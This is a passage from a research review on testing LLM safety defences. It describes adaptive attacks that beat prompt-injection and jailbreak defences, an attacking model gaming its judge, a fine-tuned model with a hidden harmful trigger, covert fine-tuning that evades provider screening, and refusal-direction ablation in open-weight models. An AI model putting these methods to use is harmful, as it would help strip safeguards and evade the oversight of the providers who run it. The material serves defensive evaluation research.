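Circuit Breakers, a method from 2024, is a more serious defence. It fine-tunes the model to disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers. Xu and colleagues tested it in their 2026 *SoK* with 13 existing attacks on two small models, one from Mistral and one from the Llama 3 family. They measured the relative drop in success,

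$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ is the rate with it. Circuit Breakers cut success by roughly three quarters on average, although the figure for a single attack and model ranged from 23% to 100%. Against the reinforcement-learning attack, it stopped nothing: Nasr and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on HarmBench.

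The attacking model reached 100% with 32 sessions of five attempts each for every request, or 160 chances to succeed. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from the number of tries rather than from adapting to the defence. The attack's score also depended on the probability the defended model assigned to a harmful target text, so the attacker needed at least grey-box access, which a hosted service that returns only text would not provide. These limits don't protect Circuit Breakers on an open-weight model, where attackers can read the probabilities and try as often as they like.

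### The ten prompt-injection defences

Nasr and colleagues tested most of the other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar while planted text tries to redirect it. Spotlighting marks off the text that the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

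| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
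| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look flawless when tested only against the fixed attack. PIGuard held up best against the search, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

Three other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. So did Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text.

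The attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this. They also left out defences in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those would fail in most of the study's scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the study does not show that every defence can be broken.

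People were the most effective attackers overall. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with one run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and two did worse.

### Why gradients don't guarantee the strongest test

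Against image classifiers, gradient attacks take little compute and are far more effective than attacks devised by people. A tester with white-box access can run one and be fairly confident that few attackers would do better. This may not hold for language models, even though an attacker with gradients has more information than one without.

According to Nasr and colleagues, gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, partly because a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. Data Sentinel's designers tested it against GCG, a gradient attack, and reported that it missed almost no attacks, but a reinforcement-learning attack that used no gradients from the target got past it every time.

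Their own experiments provide little evidence for this, because they used GCG only against RPO, where it did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Their recommendation to attack through ordinary text rests more on other evidence, including the weak GCG results on recent models described earlier. An attacker with white-box access is at least as strong as one without it, since anyone with the weights can also run every text-based attack. But a tester who runs only GCG and sees it fail may wrongly conclude that the defence has survived the worst case.

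### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence and a large amount of computing power. The first assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. The reason is that an army can change a key quickly but needs years to replace a whole system. The assumption about computing power is a separate convention in security research.

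Both assumptions are reasonable. Designs leak through publications, former employees and patient probing, and a defence that relied on secrecy may then fail everywhere at once. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing its harmless replacement request. On a Llama model, the search beat it 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy gave only modest protection. As for computing power, once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. The provider should therefore plan for the budget of its most capable attacker rather than a typical one. Today's cost estimate may also be out of date within months, as the models that write attacks improve.

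Others would judge a hosted system by how hard it is for realistic attackers to break. A search that succeeds against a fixed copy of the system might never finish against the live service, because the provider can close accounts and change the defence during the attack. *CASCADE* gives competing attacks equal query budgets partly for this reason, and notes that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations.

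An all-or-nothing standard also doesn't help a company choose a defence, because it puts RPO in the same category as Constitutional Classifiers, which took people thousands of hours to beat. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as part of a broader defence.

Their data also indicate how much effort each defence adds for an attacker. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching each raised the median number of queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 13 to 14, so they fail by this standard too. MELON looks better. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4% succeeded with MELON, or roughly one in nine compared with one in 250. The participants' skill and effort varied too much for a precise comparison, but a difference of that size would matter to a provider that bans people after repeated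 failures.

The best approach for a hosted system is probably to assume, as Kerckhoffs did, that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to measure how much effort an attack then takes. If the testers don't know the design, their hours include the time spent working it out, and the first attacker to publish it saves everyone else that time. Testers who start with the design give a figure that should stay accurate for longer. The n-gram threat model described earlier is a similar compromise, since it limits what text the attacker can use but lets the attack adapt to the filter. An attacker with an open-weight model has the whole system and unlimited private attempts, so tests of tamper resistance have to assume both.

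### The same attack on different targets

Even with a clear threat model, a success rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. When Xu and colleagues ran their 13 attacks on ten models, the probability-guided search described earlier succeeded on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and on none to OpenAI's o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Access may explain part of this difference, because the search did badly only on closed models, and closed services often return less information.

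The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of two models. GPTFuzzer, which mutates templates written by people, succeeded on 64% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 9% of those to o1-mini. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, succeeded on 27% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 68.5% for o1-mini.

Studies disagree about how well the same attack works on the same model. Chu and colleagues measured an 88% success rate for the probability-guided search on Llama 2, while *CASCADE* and Park and colleagues each measured 2%. The requests explain some of the difference. Llama 2 answered 31% of Chu and colleagues' questions with no attack, but it refused every plain request in Park and colleagues' test. The requests can't explain all of it, because Boreiko and colleagues got about 90% from a similar search with a stricter set. *CASCADE* tried prepared prompts and did not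 let attackers see the target's token probabilities, which may have removed most of the attack's strength in that test.

### When the attack fools the judge

Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels. A panel of cooperating language models came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate based on human labels, while a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66 points. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of the uneven errors described earlier. Two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

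Adaptive attacks make this problem worse because the attacker searches for whatever the judge rewards. In the test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A tester who strengthens the attack without checking the judge may end up measuring how easy the judge is to fool.

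### Operating conditions

Park and colleagues' experiment with system prompts, described earlier, tested three attacks on seven small open models, first with a default set-up and then with five prompts that each gave the model a personality trait. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, the attack was more successful with at least one ordinary personality than with the default set-up.

No personality trait consistently raised or lowered attack success. The conscientious personality that sharply raised one attack's success rate on Llama 2 raised another's by only four percentage points and left the third's unchanged. Job roles also changed success rates. On a larger Llama 2 model, where the success rate was 14% by default, a prompt that made the model a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 points, and one that made the model a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

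To summarise how much a model's robustness depends on its set-up, Park and colleagues propose the indicator

$$\text{SSI} = 1 - 2\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the success rates across set-ups, written as fractions. For the smaller Llama 2 model, one attack's six rates were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 0.20, which gives a score of 0.60. A high score means only that the results are consistent. Vicuna scored 0.98 because the attack nearly always worked, so the indicator is useless without the success rates themselves. The highest rate across realistic set-ups would tell a developer more.

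Temperature also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 models at different temperatures. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and that chance adds up over repeated tries. A test that takes one response per request would miss this increase.

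### What a defence report should state

A useful claim might read: "Ten testers who knew the design but saw only text spent 200 hours and found no prompt that worked on more than two of our 50 requests." A reader can tell what such a claim covers, and what it leaves out. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of prompt security, proposes recording these assumptions in a standard, machine-readable form. Together with the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues and the results above, this suggests that a report on a defence should give:

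- the attacker's goal, including whether the test concerns jailbreaks or prompt injections, and the requests used, with some evidence that a model ought to refuse them
- what the attacker could see, and whether they knew how the defence worked
- the number of tries per request and the total number of queries, including those to any models that helped to write the attack, along with hours of human work and whether the provider would have banned the accounts
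- the attacks tried, including the ones that failed, and how the testers adapted each one to the defence
- the success of plain requests repeated the same number of times, since a complicated attack may do no better
- how the judge decided, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack
- the model version, temperature and system prompts, with results for several realistic set-ups
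- the cost to ordinary users in mistaken refusals, worse answers and delay

The list of attacks probably needs the most attention. Xu and colleagues compared five defences, and the best, a filter that reads the model's internal activations, stopped nearly every attempt using 11 of the 13 attacks. They recommend such filters but add that researchers still need to test them against attackers who know the activations are being monitored. *CASCADE* cut attack success by 87% to 97% with layered combinations of defences, but it chose its attacks for their success on undefended models and acknowledges that it may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences.

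Developers should also keep a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an unfair comparison is often impossible to correct afterwards without detailed logs. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, then publish the code in a form that makes it easy for others to try.

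## Fine-tuning attacks through a provider's service

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer then queries that copy. The defences described so far assume that people query the model the provider tested, but fine-tuning changes the model after that testing. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so the customer has less access than someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, but more than someone who can only chat with a model.

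### What goes in and what comes back

For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts paired with ideal answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten pairs and recommends starting with 50. The service then adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, and example $i$ consists of a prompt $u_i$ and an answer $a_i$, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

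$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as GCG but changes the weights instead of the input, so a plain request may be enough to get a harmful answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a variant in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores the model's own answers, and training favours those that score well.

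Providers usually check a fine-tuning job before and after training. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a fixed severity level. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks the model if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold.

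If the job passes, the customer gets the name of a new model to query. OpenAI also returns a results file and copies of the model from the last three passes through the data, with measurements such as the loss on examples held back from training. If the job fails, both companies tell the customer which categories caused the failure.

| | Chat window | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
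| Can the user see the weights? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the user change them? | No | Yes, through examples | Yes, in any way |
| Can the provider inspect the user's training data? | There is none | Yes | No |
| Can the provider filter queries and answers? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the risk widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own hardware, using small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

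| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 10 harmful examples | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, fine-tuning on ten examples updated the weights only five times, whereas the model's safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about malware or fraud, but they were enough to teach it to stop refusing requests, including ones it had not seen in training. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training of this kind changes a model only superficially.

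OpenAI's screening did not flag any of this data at the time. Qi and colleagues expected the screening to improve, so they also wrote ten examples with no harmful content. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples, but fine-tuning on them still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to as much as 87.3%.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on popular public datasets for making models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

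| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Harmless data weakened refusals in every case, though much less than the attacks did. In all the tests, refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories.

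Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may partly forget its safety training while it learns something else, as neural networks often do. Or training that rewards only helpfulness may conflict with earlier training that rewarded refusal.

An honest customer is unlikely to notice that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren. It will check whether the tutoring has improved, but it may never ask the new model how to make a weapon, because the original refused. The provider, for its part, can't tell from weak refusals alone whether a tuned model came from an attacker or from a company like this one.

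### Newer models, and a service that is closing

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are long obsolete, and providers have added checks since 2023. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a 2025 FAR.AI paper, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues tested whether those checks stopped fine-tuning attacks. They attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which hosted the Claude model, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

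One attack trains a model to be unusually susceptible to a particular jailbreak prompt, which the attacker then uses. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The strongest version of the attack scored 0.8 or more on every model tested. Several good jailbreaks that used only prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. Attacking GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in total, including ten minutes of an engineer's time.

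Three of the four tuned OpenAI models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, while GPT-4.1 mini got worse. By contrast, the prompt disguises that Cunningham and colleagues studied made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. An attacker who needs expert help therefore has more to gain from fine-tuning than from such a disguise. However, the judge did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the scores are a better measure of the models' willingness to help than of the danger they pose.

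In several cases the newer models were easier to attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Murphy and colleagues say they have no solution. They recommend that companies treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin", which is equally capable but has no safeguards.

OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off those that had not queried a tuned model in the past 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they came from. That may happen soon afterwards, since Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and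 GPT-4.1 will leave OpenAI's developer service on 14 January 2027.

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so the closure doesn't show that the attacks were unstoppable. Customers can't use this route on the company's current flagship models, because the supervised service covers only the GPT-4.1 family. Other companies also sell fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) published instructions for fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its Foundry platform, which also offers open models. The FAR.AI tests covered models from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well a service for newer models would resist these attacks.

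### Why screening one example at a time has limits

A typical screening tool gives each training example $x_i$ a score $s(x_i)$ for how harmful it looks. Under the strictest rule, the provider rejects the whole dataset if

$$\max_i s(x_i) > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. OpenAI applied a rule like this in 2025, when a single flagged example was enough to sink a job, according to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025).

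Training, however, responds to all the examples together. For a small amount of training, the change to the weights is roughly

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i)$$

where $\ell(x_i)$ is the loss on one example, $\nabla_\theta$ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Many small pushes in the same direction add up to a large one, even if no single example looks odd. The Alpaca result is an innocent case of this. A reviewer could read every line of that dataset, find nothing to object to, and still approve a job that weakens the model's refusals.

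Attackers can produce the same mismatch deliberately. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) made GPT-4 act on harmful instructions 99% of the time while passing OpenAI's data screening and several other checks. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that an attack can succeed even when every training example and every later query is harmless on its own, so a better classifier wouldn't fix the problem if it still checked one item at a time. They tested only multiple-choice questions and don't consider their attack the most practical one available.

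A provider could examine examples together, but a dataset of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs, and the pattern that matters may involve hundreds of examples. Davies and colleagues call this a diffuse threat, in which individually harmless steps lead to an unacceptable result. Looking for such patterns takes a lot of resources and tends to raise false alarms, so they urge providers to add defences that don't depend on judging each item on its own.

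### Every returned number is a form of access

*Fun-tuning* (2025) found that the training losses reported by Gemini's fine-tuning interface could guide prompt-injection attacks on the closed model. Losses are computed from token probabilities, so a provider that hides those probabilities in its chat service but reports losses in its fine-tuning service still reveals some of the hidden information. This gives the customer grey-box access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats leaks from the interface as a separate kind of attack from those that corrupt the model through its training data.

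An error message that names the safety categories a dataset failed helps an honest customer repair the dataset, but it also shows an attacker which check to work on next. McKenzie and colleagues' attack similarly relied on seeing which layer had blocked it. A provider's threat model for its fine-tuning service should therefore list everything the service returns, including error messages.

### Checking the data and the training

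Data screening can stop the crudest attack, in which someone uploads openly harmful examples, before the provider spends anything on training. How well it works depends on the screening tool. Qi and colleagues ran three general moderation tools on 100 harmful examples, and each flagged 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given the usage policy in its prompt, flagged all 100. OpenAI's own screening had improved by 2024, when it flagged 99% of an openly harmful dataset that Halawi and colleagues submitted for comparison.

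Screening reduces honest customers' privacy, because the provider has to inspect data that may include medical records or trade secrets. Microsoft tries to limit this by running the checks in a private workspace for each customer and keeping only the verdict. Strict screening could also block legitimate projects that need unpleasant text, such as training a model to recognise threats.

A provider can also mix its own safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, into every job. This helps most against accidental loss and unsophisticated attacks. Qi and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

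| Customer's data | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without safety examples | Fine-tuned with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| Ten examples that passed screening | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 added) |

The refusals never fully recovered. When the number of safety examples for Alpaca was doubled to 1,000, the harmfulness rate was slightly higher, at 22.1%. The extra examples also lengthen training and could make the customer's model refuse too much, a trade-off that Qi and colleagues did not measure.

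### Testing the tuned model

A safety test after training is the best protection for honest customers, because a model that has lost its refusals by accident should behave the same way in the test as it does in use. Deliberate attacks are harder to catch, because an attacker can train the model to give harmful answers mainly when a request contains a hidden trigger. A model that Qi and colleagues trained this way gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

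Safety tests also reject models trained for harmless purposes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests, and so did a new model trained on an older dataset that had previously passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before resubmitting rejected jobs.

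A more thorough approach is to investigate each fine-tuning job as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model the training data and let it query both the original and the fine-tuned model. This auditing agent could adapt its tests to what it found in the data, and then gave the job a risk score. The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks whose data passed ordinary moderation and on five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times.

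| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All of the above | 35.6% |
| Training data with summaries, questions, adapted tests and code | 56.2% |

The agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, which is an advance on screening. However, a single audit could change the headline detection rate considerably, because that rate allows 1% false alarms and only 100 audits were of harmless jobs. If the provider tolerates no false alarms, detection with the fullest set of tools falls to 6.2%, while a smaller set still detects 45.3%. Some of the agent's mistakes involved harmless jobs that had in fact weakened the model, which it had trouble telling from attacks.

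Wrongly flagging even 1% of honest jobs would be a burden on a large service. OpenAI has said that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models after the service launched in August 2023. At that error rate, an auditor would wrongly flag 2,000 out of 200,000 honest jobs. The rate might be lower in practice, because Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult harmless cases, such as data in Kashmiri. A provider could also send flagged jobs to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them, but this would delay the customer's job and expose the data to another person.

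### Keeping the safeguards outside the customer's reach

Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change a separate safeguard classifier that the provider runs around it, so the classifier can block a harmful answer even if every earlier check has failed. The classifier is less useful when the attacker has also made the harmful answers hard to recognise, as Halawi and colleagues did. A detector that uses the main model's activations needs extra care, because fine-tuning may make them differ from those it was trained on. False alarms are a particular problem with fine-tuned models, since customers may have paid for fine-tuning because their questions are unusual.

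Vetting customers helps against attacks that no technical check would recognise. Halawi and colleagues suggest limiting fine-tuning of models far more capable than the open ones, for example by offering it only to trusted partners and monitoring how they use it. OpenAI was already restricting GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners when the paper was published. Vetting does not stop customers from weakening a model's refusals by accident, which a reputable hospital can do as easily as anyone else. It also favours large, established companies over students, independent researchers and new businesses, who may have no record for the provider to check.

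Finally, the provider can round or withhold the losses it reports, and replace detailed failure messages with a plain rejection. This makes the interface less useful for guiding attacks on the model, but doesn't stop anyone from training on bad data. Honest customers would also lose figures they use to notice when a model has started memorising its examples instead of learning from them. A provider might reasonably give vetted customers the exact losses and everyone else rounded ones, although rounding also hides the small improvements that careful customers look for.

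## Open-weight models and safeguards the holder can remove

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to their own computer, and the developer loses nearly every defence described so far. It can't monitor users or close accounts, and the holder can leave out any filters and try attacks without limit. If the developer discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a better version, but it can't recall the old copies, which keep working.

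Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, which the holder can change, and many people do. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that had been fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Vicens, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reported for Reuters in January 2026 that researchers had found hundreds of installations of open models whose operators had removed the guardrails. A person who wants an unrestricted model may not need to attack one, because they can use a model that someone else has already modified.

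### What the holder can change

The most familiar way to remove the safeguards is further training. It works as it does in a fine-tuning service, except that nobody screens the data or tests the result.

The holder can also give the model inputs that aren't words. Before a model processes a token, it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that stands for that token. A chat user can enter only the vectors of real tokens, but someone with the weights can skip the lookup and enter any numbers. Because these numbers can be adjusted in small steps, gradients guide the search much better than they do in GCG, which has to choose among whole tokens. The resulting input may not correspond to any text, which would make it useless against a hosted model but not against a copy the holder runs.

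The holder can also alter the model's activations. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that research on protecting open models has focused too much on retraining. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources, and may never need to change the weights.

### Refusal along a single direction

The best-known evidence that refusals are easy to disable comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, and found that refusal in each largely depended on the single "refusal direction" described earlier.

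The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but answered many of them after the researchers erased this direction from the activations. When the researchers added the direction, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights, which took no further training and no examples of harmful answers. They measured the effect on 159 requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt:

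| Model | Unedited model | Edited model with system prompt | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The larger Llama-2 models look fairly robust with the system prompt, which tells the model to be safe. But whoever runs an open-weight model writes its system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one. Larger models were not consistently harder to alter.

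Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Some components of refusal remained after the researchers erased a direction, but pushing a model along any of the directions had much the same effect. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished refusal from the model's internal recognition that a request is harmful, which can persist when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

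These findings correct the theory more than they help the defender, because a holder needs to remove only enough components of refusal to get answers. The edit also leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact, including its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Refusal training alone therefore can't make it safe to publish a model with dangerous abilities.

One response is to make refusal depend on more of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, identify the neurons on which a model's refusals depend most, then gradually switch them off while fine-tuning the model to refuse without them. On four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this made erasing a single refusal direction much less effective and cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%. However, the paper's threat model excludes fine-tuning attacks. An attacker with the weights can choose whichever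 method works, so a defence against one kind of tampering mostly helps against attackers who don't know another.

### Training a model to resist retraining

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes TAR, a method for making safeguards withstand fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker who can change the weights freely but has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. The paper excludes attackers with enough computing power for a large share of the original training, because they could build their own model without safeguards.

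The method first applies an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal handling of a dangerous subject. It then rehearses the attack. In each round, the software runs a short simulated fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how much of the dangerous ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

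$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

The first term is an average over many simulated attacks, and is low when the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous subject. The second is low when the model the developer will publish is still good at everything else. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each goal.

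$L_{\text{tamper}}$ was difficult to choose. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply during the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then brought it back down. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model, so that it spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

They tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, using WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge related to weapons. The questions don't ask for anything directly hazardous, and guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that also scrambles internal representations but doesn't train against simulated attacks. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

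| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU lost almost all its effect. The TAR models still scored close to chance, but they also scored an average of 10.6 percentage points lower on unrelated subjects. TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals, which matter most for jailbreaks. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

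### The same attacks, run again

An average over 26 attacks is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can run several and keep the best result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by repeating the original tests of TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise is a defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise.

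RepNoise's designers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. With two of the original paper's training settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

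TAR failed in a similar way. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original study, which had reported that two failed completely and one raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Someone who holds the weights can easily run an attack five times, and nobody will see the failed runs.

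They also found that some runs had failed because the first steps of fine-tuning changed TAR's weights so sharply that they probably damaged the model. A small change to the training schedule avoided this, and the attack then worked consistently. TAR had apparently made the start of the attack unstable without removing the knowledge. Even fine-tuning on the harmless biology text that TAR was meant to preserve could largely restore the model's score.

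The side effects were worse than the original tests had shown. The second published version of TAR solved only 4.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and often answered questions like "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Protecting one subject also weakened refusals elsewhere, raising the rate of harmful answers on one test of general harmful requests from 4.3% to 18.8%.

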